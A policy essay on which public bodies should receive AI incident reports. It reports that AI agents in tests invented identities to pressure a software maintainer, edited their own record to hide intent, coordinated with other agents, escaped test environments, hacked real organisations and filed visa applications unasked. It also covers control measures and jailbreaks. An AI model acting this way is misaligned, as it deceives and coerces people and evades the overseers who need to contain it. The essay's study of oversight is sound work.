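The agent used Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused. Another agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

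AISI notified GitHub and other affected parties, published its account, and said it intended to have METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, carry out an independent review. It admitted that the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and that nothing monitored the test as it ran.

AISI disclosed this candidly, but it was reporting on itself. Other testers have the same problem. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside lab ran, according to Fischer and Presta. An institute that both ran tests and received incident reports would sometimes have to judge its own mistakes, so incidents during its tests should be reported to another body.

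### What technical staff can do with a report

Most incident reports describe a single event, and the reader wants to know how likely it is to happen again. AISI could estimate this because it had run the same task many times. An agent acted outside the test's scope in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the runs with the other five models. These rates are rough, partly because some agents built on what others had left behind, and partly because faulty instructions made some agents believe the task had no legitimate solution.

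An institute could do the same with a company's report, but rare failures take many attempts to reproduce. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 runs, an investigator would have a 99% chance of seeing a failure as common as Mythos 5's, but only a 44% chance of seeing one as rare as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Raising that chance to 95% would take just over 100 runs. A regulator that had an engineer try only a few runs could easily conclude that the company had fixed a problem that was still there.

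The investigator also needs access to the model involved in the incident, which may be unreleased, and sometimes needs its filters off. AISI and CAISI already have arrangements for this. They can also check whether a newer model has the same fault. On 28 September, AISI published a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The July agent had attempted the same kind of attack.

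Developers also seem to trust the institutes, which cannot fine them. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models.

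*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) names both institutes among the government bodies to which developers could report incidents and near misses. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal is some evidence of what a developer might accept. Developers would receive safety information from the others in return, but only if they contributed reports themselves.

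This evidence of trust mostly concerns testing, though. A company that lets an institute test its model gets free expert help and a safer product, while reporting an incident brings extra work and perhaps bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic could cooperate sincerely on testing and still be slow to report a break-in by an AI agent.

### Goodwill and politics

The institutes have the expertise a receiving body needs, but they clearly lack the legal power. Kolt and colleagues add that the body should be independent enough to act impartially, but the institutes' independence is doubtful.

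An institute that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests has a reason not to publish an embarrassing analysis of a reported incident, because the developer could delay giving it the next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access to unreleased models is already under threat. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

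Ministers can also redirect an institute. In October 2026 the White House was planning to take over three of CAISI's senior officials, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official said this would bring CAISI's leadership closer to where decisions on AI are made. The move might get their warnings heard sooner. But a company that had confided in technical staff at a standards institute could find those staff working for the president's advisers. Congress could limit this risk by fixing in law what CAISI may do with incident reports and who may see them.

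Changing priorities also affect which reports an institute would take seriously. CAISI is supposed to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A report about recruitment software that rejects women would be unlikely to get attention there, however well CAISI's engineers understood the software.

Finally, no one is required to act on an institute's warning. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that CAISI has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions, even though its parent department, Commerce, formally imposed the export controls.

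In Britain, ministers who received a warning would themselves have few powers to act on it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, statutory access to models and a power to stop them. Ministers have been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026).

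### Where institutes receive reports now

Few institutes have a formal channel for incident reports, and no company has to use the ones that exist.

| Institute | Channel for incident reports | Work on incidents so far |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No legal duty to report to it | Investigated and published its own incident; tests newer models for similar behaviour |
| CAISI | Voluntary notices, under the October 2026 federal guidance | Co-wrote the guidance; helps to bring AI into incident response standards |
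| Australia's AI Safety Institute | None that OpenAI used in the Medicare case | Learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | None apparent | Publishes guidance for organisations |

Japan AISI's guidance is that organisations should assume incidents will happen and make sure they can see what an AI system is doing and contain it, partly so that they don't have to shut down everything when one system misbehaves. This advice is useful, but it doesn't give the government a way to learn of incidents.

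Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have led an investigation into the Hugging Face or Medicare break-ins. AISI says it is working with Anthropic and OpenAI on its own July incident. Britain may soon give AISI a larger role, because the government announced new incident response measures for AI threats in October (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were among the bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but neither regulates AI companies.

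### Analysis without receipt

An institute can also analyse reports that another body receives. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the government department responsible for technology set up incident reporting and that the institute use the reports to spot early warnings of larger harms. No country seems to have written this into law. The EU comes close, because its AI Office receives the reports and can appoint independent experts to examine the model. In the US, the main bills in Congress would send reports to the Commerce Department, which could ask CAISI to analyse them.

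Suppose a regulator received a report that an AI agent had copied its own weights to an outside server. The regulator would check that the report was complete and order the developer to preserve the logs and the exact version of the model. It would send the technical part to the institute, which would try to reproduce the behaviour and see whether other developers' models did the same. The regulator would then decide whether to order a correction or impose a fine. The developer could not refuse access, although it can refuse when the institute asks on its own behalf.

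This arrangement would not produce the candour of NASA's aviation scheme. The regulator would see the company's name from the start, so the company would write as carefully as it would to any regulator. Companies might also become warier of voluntary testing if they thought the institute would pass on whatever it found. The institute could promise to keep its testing results separate from its incident work, but in a small team the same people would probably handle both.

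The regulator might also ignore the institute's analysis. US transport law partly addresses this problem. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends the transport secretary a safety recommendation, the secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would create a record of what officials knew and why they had not acted, though it would not force the regulator to follow the institute's advice. Urgent findings, such as those about an AI agent that has not yet been contained, would need a reply within hours.

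California could try a modest version now. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the federal government, so the agency could ask CAISI to analyse the difficult ones without a new law. It would first want an agreement on confidentiality, especially if CAISI's leaders are going to work from the White House. Britain already has its institute, but parliament would have to require the reports and choose a regulator to receive them.

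## Are cybersecurity agencies the natural place to report?

A cybersecurity agency is a natural place to report an AI incident that involves a break-in, whether someone attacked the AI system or an AI agent attacked someone else. Its analysts work at night, know how to keep secrets and already receive reports from companies. It is a poor place to report most other AI incidents. If a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, for example, the analysts have no intruder to expel or security hole to close.

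### Why governments turn to them

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, takes reports around the clock and can send a team to help a victim. Its counterparts abroad offer similar services. OpenAI could have phoned the Australian Cyber Security Centre's hotline at any hour instead of emailing an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. The agencies also work together. In May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). California's lawmakers may have had similar strengths in mind when they assigned AI incident reports to an office with its own cybersecurity centre.

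Cybersecurity agencies have long had to warn many people about a danger without helping attackers. One of their tools is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share information, from "red" (nobody else) to "clear" (anyone). A report on how an AI agent escaped could use the same labels.

The US also has an administrative reason for sending reports to cybersecurity agencies. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, called for making AI incident response part of "existing incident response doctrine", most of which concerns cyberattacks. Wei and Heim think the recommendation was mostly about security. After its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, NIST listed updating its cyber incident response guidelines among its next steps.

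It is less certain whether CISA has the staff. The agency lost about a third of its workforce in 2025 and was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). It also has no visible place in the White House's new AI task force, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

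### CISA's reporting rule

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It applies to organisations in 16 sectors, including hospitals, banks, power companies and water suppliers. They will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The 72 hours start when the organisation reasonably believes the incident has happened.

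CIRCIA has rules on several matters that the AI laws do not address. Other federal agencies that receive a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. Regulators generally may not punish a company for what it tells CISA, which should make companies more candid. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it can demand information and then issue a subpoena, a power that SB 53 does not give Cal OES.

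None of this is in force yet, because CISA has to write a detailed rule first. The Act required the final version by autumn 2025 (Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA later aimed for May 2026, then for September. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

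The scope of CISA's reporting rule may still change. The 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports by 2033. In June 2026 CISA held town halls to hear more views on the draft. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) interprets them as a sign that the rule will change. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that officials took care to fit the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

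Until the rule takes effect, most companies report to CISA voluntarily. An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. It expired in October 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily (JD Supra, *On the Sixth Day of Data*). In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked for a ten-year renewal, citing threats from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

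CIRCIA will cover some AI incidents that the state laws miss. California, for example, does not require a report when a foreign spy agency merely copies a frontier model's weights. Under CISA's draft, the theft would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and a large AI developer would probably count as part of the information technology sector. The developer would then have 72 hours to report the theft.

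The law is less useful when an AI agent is the attacker, because the duty to report falls on the victim. US federal agencies already have to notify CISA within an hour of identifying a cyber incident. If OpenAI's agent had hacked the American Medicare programme instead of Australia's, this rule would have applied to the health officials who run it, but not to OpenAI. The hour would not have started until those officials noticed the breach, and Services Australia learned of its breach only from OpenAI's email, 12 weeks after it happened.

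### The October 2026 guidance

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 puts the responsibility on the developer instead. Over the preceding summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

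The guidance is voluntary. Its ten practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say some may also suit businesses that use such agents.

Under its definition, a control incident is a significant action that nobody, including an attacker, instructed and that breaches the operator's limits, stated or unstated. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent may cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment, contacting outsiders or moving machinery without permission.

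The guidance's split between control incidents and cybersecurity incidents is close to an older distinction between safety and security. A security incident involves an adversary, who may attack the AI system or use it against someone else. In a safety incident, the system causes or nearly causes harm without any attacker. The table applies the federal definitions to real and invented cases.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
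|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | No |
| Hidden instructions in a web page make an agent leak a customer's emails | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications on the real government website | Not in the usual sense | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself | No | Probably not |
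| A benefits system wrongly refuses people with disabilities | No | No |

Some of the practices are meant to be in place before anything goes wrong. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway, look for places where agents could leave notes for one another or copy their own weights, and be able to stop an agent quickly. The agencies also advise developers to rehearse incidents, define their own criteria for severity, and open a channel through which outsiders can report trouble. Such a channel would have helped anyone who noticed an unfamiliar agent in their network and did not know whom to call.

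Hoefer explains that after an incident, the developer should preserve the evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause. Before the agents resume work, it should write an after-action report and strengthen its controls. Johnson adds that senior executives should help decide whether to pause or restart a project. Finally, the developer should report the incident to the people affected, the government and the public. Developers can share information about incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA.

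A regulator would want much the same evidence, so a company that followed the guidance would already have most of what a good report needs. The records are also useful if the company reports to nobody, because investigators may ask for them later.

The weak point is how companies decide what to report. The agencies have left a common severity scale for future work, so each company will judge for itself which incidents are serious. The press release from NSA (2026) makes this harder by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, although the guidance itself doesn't require real-world impacts. A company that relied on the press release might not count an agent that got out of its test environment and did nothing else, the kind of case an investigator would most like to hear about early.

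Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. He has a point, because the guidance is mainly for developers, who are free to ignore it. A hospital or government office therefore cannot count on being told that an agent has been inside its systems.

### Incidents with no intruder

People who report to a cybersecurity agency normally answer questions about an attack. In November 2026 CISA revised its form to help analysts prioritise reports and spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). Mascellino reports that it also added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. These changes are sensible, but a mother who wants to report what a chatbot wrote to her son has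 no attack technique to enter, and her report would share only the use of a computer with the others.

Government decisions can also go badly wrong without a security breach. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide who had committed fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. No one had broken in, and the system had stayed online throughout, so a security analyst could have examined it and truthfully reported that it was secure. The software used fairly simple rules, and a modern AI system could make the same kind of mistake less visibly.

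Such a report could also be overlooked. CISA estimates that it will receive 210,000 reports by 2033, or roughly 70 a day once the rule is running. An analyst choosing between a ransomware attack on a water company and a complaint about a benefits decision will rightly handle the attack first. The complaint should go to another body, and CISA would have to know which one.

In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) treats this as a gap that organisations can address through training. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs exercises in which teams respond to AI failures. In one, a data scientist finds bias in a tool that officials are using to judge whether a politically sensitive video is fake. The team has to decide what to do about the judgements the tool has already made, a problem that expelling an intruder would not solve.

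Cyber investigators' usual methods are an imperfect fit even for a break-in by an AI agent. They often try to identify a person whom prosecutors can charge. The main US computer crime law requires proof that the attacker intentionally gained access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself. Most reported attacks by agents also exposed no personal data, so data breach laws would often not apply either.

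### Why a model cannot simply be patched

When a security researcher discovers a flaw in a program, an engineer usually finds the faulty code, changes it, checks that the attack no longer works and releases the new version. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) set out standard steps for federal agencies, from identifying a problem to tracking whether everyone has dealt with it. Tracking is possible because every copy of the same version has the same flaw and either has the patch or does not.

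A large AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. No engineer can point to the ones that make it encourage self-harm, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. A developer can add a filter, change the model's standing instructions, train it further on better examples, or go back to an older version. The first three usually make the failure rarer without ruling it out.

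In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had retrained its GPT-5 model to respond better. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. It still failed in about one difficult conversation in eleven, and a vulnerability analyst would not normally close a case while a flaw still occurred that often.

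Further training can also cause new problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Going back to the old version worked because that version was acceptable, but it would not help with a fault that every earlier version shares.

Correcting the software is only part of the remedy for a biased benefits system. Someone has to decide how large a difference in error rates between groups is tolerable, which is a legal and political question. People who were wrongly refused benefits must also be paid the money they were owed.

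Cybersecurity staff could fairly reply that they deal with imperfect fixes too. No update stops employees from clicking on fraudulent links, so companies train them, limit what each account can do and watch for trouble. The October guidance takes the same approach to agents by advising developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Fixes to AI models can reach users faster than ordinary patches, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, though it cannot do this for a model whose weights people have downloaded.

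A cybersecurity agency could receive reports about model behaviour if it changed its test for closing a case. It would have to ask how often the failure happened before and after the fix, and it would need someone able to check the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute measured rates like these after its own incident, but most cyber agencies lack the staff or model access to do the same.

### China's cyberspace authority

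China avoids part of this problem because its leading AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also oversees cybersecurity and online content. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim.

China's August 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to give users a way to complain. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model (for example, through further training), and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. The rules name several ministries alongside the Cyberspace Administration of China, so it is not the only possible recipient of these reports.

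Separate CAC rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. Their deadlines are much shorter than America's and depend on who was affected.

| What happened in China | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public AI service produces illegal content | The company that provides it | The "relevant competent departments", which include the CAC | Promptly |
| A serious cyber incident at critical infrastructure | The operator | The regulator for its sector and the police | 1 hour |
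| A serious cyber incident at a central government body | The body | Its own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| A serious cyber incident at another organisation | The organisation | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

An incident can qualify as "serious" if it leaks more than a million people's personal data or causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators can report through a national hotline, 12387. The rules count damage from software defects and human error as well as from attacks, and in this respect they fit AI failures better than CIRCIA does. However, they cover only harm to networks, data and the services that run on them.

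The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can do far more with a report than the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can. It can order a company to correct or suspend a service, without referring the report to another agency. It often knows the service already, because companies must pass a security assessment and register before they launch one that could influence public opinion.

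But what companies report depends on the authority's priorities. In China, "illegal content" includes material that incites subversion or harms national unity, so a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party is a clear case for a report. Unfair treatment is a less clear case. The 2023 rules require developers to prevent discrimination, but the duty to report is tied to illegal content, and a biased benefits system may produce none. The CAC has paid more attention to self-harm. Its December 2025 draft rules on companion chatbots called for a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide.

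The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory during a test, as American agents did in 2026, the rules would not require its developer to report the escape. The organisation whose network the agent entered might have to report the intrusion as a cyber incident, if it noticed and the damage was serious enough.

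## Who should be told about weapons-related capabilities?

A developer that finds its model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon should tell officials who have both security clearances and weapons expertise. Such a finding is hard to report in the ordinary way because a full account would explain how to get the dangerous help. No US federal law clearly names a recipient for these reports. The White House has asked a Pentagon official to design a channel for incident reports, but by early December 2026 it had not published one.

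### Why an ordinary report is a problem

Suppose testers discover that a series of questions gets a model to correct the mistakes in a beginner's plan for a weapon. An engineer handling a normal bug report wants the exact questions and answers to reproduce the fault, but here they are dangerous and could spread if the report were stolen or carelessly forwarded. The recipient also has to judge whether the model's advice is correct, since useless advice is much less of a threat. Few people can do that, and many of them trained in classified programmes.

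The law also treats nuclear weapons differently from biological and chemical ones. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. An AI company could therefore hold material that its own staff may not legally read. Biology and chemistry have no such rule, so in those fields the government can generally classify only information it owns or controls.

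Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011, after two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked journals to publish the conclusions without the methods. It reversed its advice in March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, and the journals published both. One difficulty was that nobody had a practical way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them.

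Developers can share their conclusions about a model's weapons-related capabilities more easily than the evidence behind them. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it applied stricter safeguards without publishing the sensitive tests. Under a similar reporting scheme, the developer would send a short notice naming the model, the type of weapon and who can use the model. Examiners with security clearance would then look at the evidence in a secure room or question the model themselves.

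Most incident laws would not require even the short notice, because discovering a weapons-related capability does not itself harm anyone. California's SB 53, for example, mostly requires reports only after an injury. The EU instead gets the information before release, from developers that follow its Code of Practice and report on their models' most serious risks, including weapons. President Biden's October 2023 executive order similarly required developers of the largest models to give the US government their safety test results, including those on biological weapons, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

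### A regime with a 24-hour notice

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legally mandated, three-phase scheme for the United States that would treat a finding that an AI system has weapons-related capabilities as an incident. The scheme covers only extreme threats, such as weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control of an AI system.

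In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. The case is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. It might claim that the model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The developer must then report "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. If a later study showed that novices did much better with the model, the developer would have to report it, even if nobody had tried to make a weapon.

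In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. It could use a phone line or inbox staffed at all hours. The first notice would briefly describe what happened, the effects and the developer's response so far. If harm were under way, the agency would coordinate containment, for example by getting other agencies to speed up vaccine production after an attack with an engineered pathogen.

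In the final phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defenses", the agency looks for the root cause. It could demand documents, question the model extensively and examine some of its inner workings. It could then order every relevant developer, including those that had reported nothing, to change its safety and security procedures. This power is valuable for weapons risks because models of similar ability are likely to contain similar knowledge.

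The scheme's main strength is that developers decide in advance what they will report. Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly" lead to harm, which a night shift without the right experts might struggle to apply. But the scheme also rewards developers for claiming as little as possible. Ortega admits this and suggests the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims bring back much of the judgement the definition was meant to remove.

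In a hypothetical study, five of 50 novices complete a laboratory task without the model and ten of 50 complete it with the model. The success rate has doubled, but the study is so small that the gap could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the result weakens the claim. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence to future research, and nobody can run a larger study in 24 hours. The agency would probably have to accept early notices marked as uncertain and avoid punishing companies for false alarms.

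The scheme also covers only models already available to the public. Developers usually test for weapons risks before release, and the escapes of 2026 mostly happened during internal work. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use. The proposal doesn't settle what to do about models whose weights anyone can download, which nobody can recall.

### Do nuclear power, aviation and life sciences fit?

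Ortega justifies each part of the scheme by pointing to US industries that could also, in the worst case, kill thousands of people quickly.

| Field | First notice | Example of a reportable event | Who can require changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), within 1 to 24 hours | A safety system fails when nobody needs it | The NRC |
| Aviation | National Transportation Safety Board, immediately | Fire in flight | The FAA |
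| Genetic engineering research | National Institutes of Health (NIH), within 24 hours | An organism escapes containment | The NIH, mainly through its funding |
| Frontier AI, under the proposal | A government agency, within 24 hours | A test contradicts a safety claim | The same agency |

Nuclear power is the best precedent for reporting before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 a utility notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because a structure that helps contain radiation had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. But a plant operator can quickly find out whether such a structure works, whereas an AI developer may need weeks of experiments to learn how much a model helps a novice make a weapon. The NRC also licenses every reactor and can shut one down. No US agency licenses AI models, so Congress would have to create the powers that a similar scheme for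 AI needs.

Aviation fits less well. The deadliest accident, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and Ortega reaches thousands of deaths only by counting the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines can usually share the lessons of a crash without helping anyone cause another. US aviation also separates the accident investigator from the regulator, while Ortega's agency would do both jobs, which could make companies less candid.

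Life-science research is the closest match, because an escaped organism can spread and a published method can be dangerous in itself. Unlike an escape, which happens at a particular time and place, a model's capability may have been present in every copy since training, so restricting access to the model may be the only way to contain it.

In all three fields, the first notice goes to a civilian body, and much of the information becomes public. The NRC, for instance, publishes most of the notices it receives. The comparison therefore supports fast reporting to a strong civilian regulator more than reporting to an intelligence or defence body.

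### The Super Intelligence Force

Washington's autumn 2026 arrangements involve senior national security officials but have almost none of the legal powers Ortega wants. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

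On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Clayton and Michael at least work in organisations that handle secrets every day. But according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the Force has no statutory authority or budget, and the accord carries no penalties. The executive order renaming AI, which Trump signed the same day as the accord, did not change that.

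The Force soon acted as if it had authority. After Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications, the Force told companies to report rogue behaviour immediately and fix it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

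At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on biosecurity and other subjects. It did not discuss new laws or rules. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael's task is to build a system that warns the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other issues.

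A jailbreak that unlocked advice on weapons would clearly belong in this system. A developer's discovery that its new model could give such advice would belong only if it counted as one of the "other issues". The voluntary federal guidance published the next day doesn't fill this gap, because a model that answers a user's question has not caused a control incident.

By mid-November the Force had moved from threats towards incentives. On 12 November it discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's site, says officials also advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for those who report. The post describes the beneficiaries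 as AI companies, so it is unclear whether the offer is meant for developers, victims of attacks, or both. Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with the companies.

On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines under the accord. The six companies agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these commitments, none of which concerns incident reports. Two months after the Force demanded immediate disclosure, developers still had no published instructions on whom to tell about a weapons-related finding.

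Companies may report anyway, because the government can penalize them in other ways. Michael has vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, if they don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The threat is credible because the government already imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026. But threats without rules are a poor way to get candid reports, because a company cannot tell which findings it must disclose or what will happen afterwards, and it has to confide in officials who may be in a dispute with it. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Michael's department clashed with Anthropic early in 2026 over the company's limits on military use of its models. IFP, a think tank, sensibly recommends that Congress legislate on incident reporting and that the White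 House set clear roles for each agency.

### The Energy Department

The Department of Energy may be best qualified to receive nuclear findings. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and its laboratories employ scientists with security clearances, who could test a model in secret on their supercomputers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes the general point that no company can match the federal government's access to classified intelligence.

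The department has already shown how cleared experts can help a company without telling it secrets. It began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024 and later gave the company a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations and build a filter, which it said in August 2025 was 96% accurate in early tests.

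In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King named the Energy Department as one possible body to oversee extreme AI risks, but the bill that followed in December would have given that role to the Department of Commerce. The 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Although the bill has no standing system for incident reports, compulsory testing might uncover weapons capabilities that a company had missed or kept quiet about.

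The case is weaker for biology. Some of the department's laboratories study biological threats, but much of the government's expertise on them is in the health department, the agriculture department and the army. The department has no regulatory power over AI companies, so another agency would have to restrict a model. Congress could still let the department examine the evidence for whichever body receives the short notice, with health and defence specialists joining for biological and chemical cases. A developer should not have to decide which laboratory to call, particularly when a model gives dangerous help in more than one field.

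### What developers tell one another

In March 2025 the companies in the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern". These include capabilities that could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike most incident laws, the agreement covers findings made before anyone has been harmed.

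Recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or tests. FMF says it also built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. If one developer found that a certain kind of question got past its safeguards, the others could check their own models within days. FMF reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

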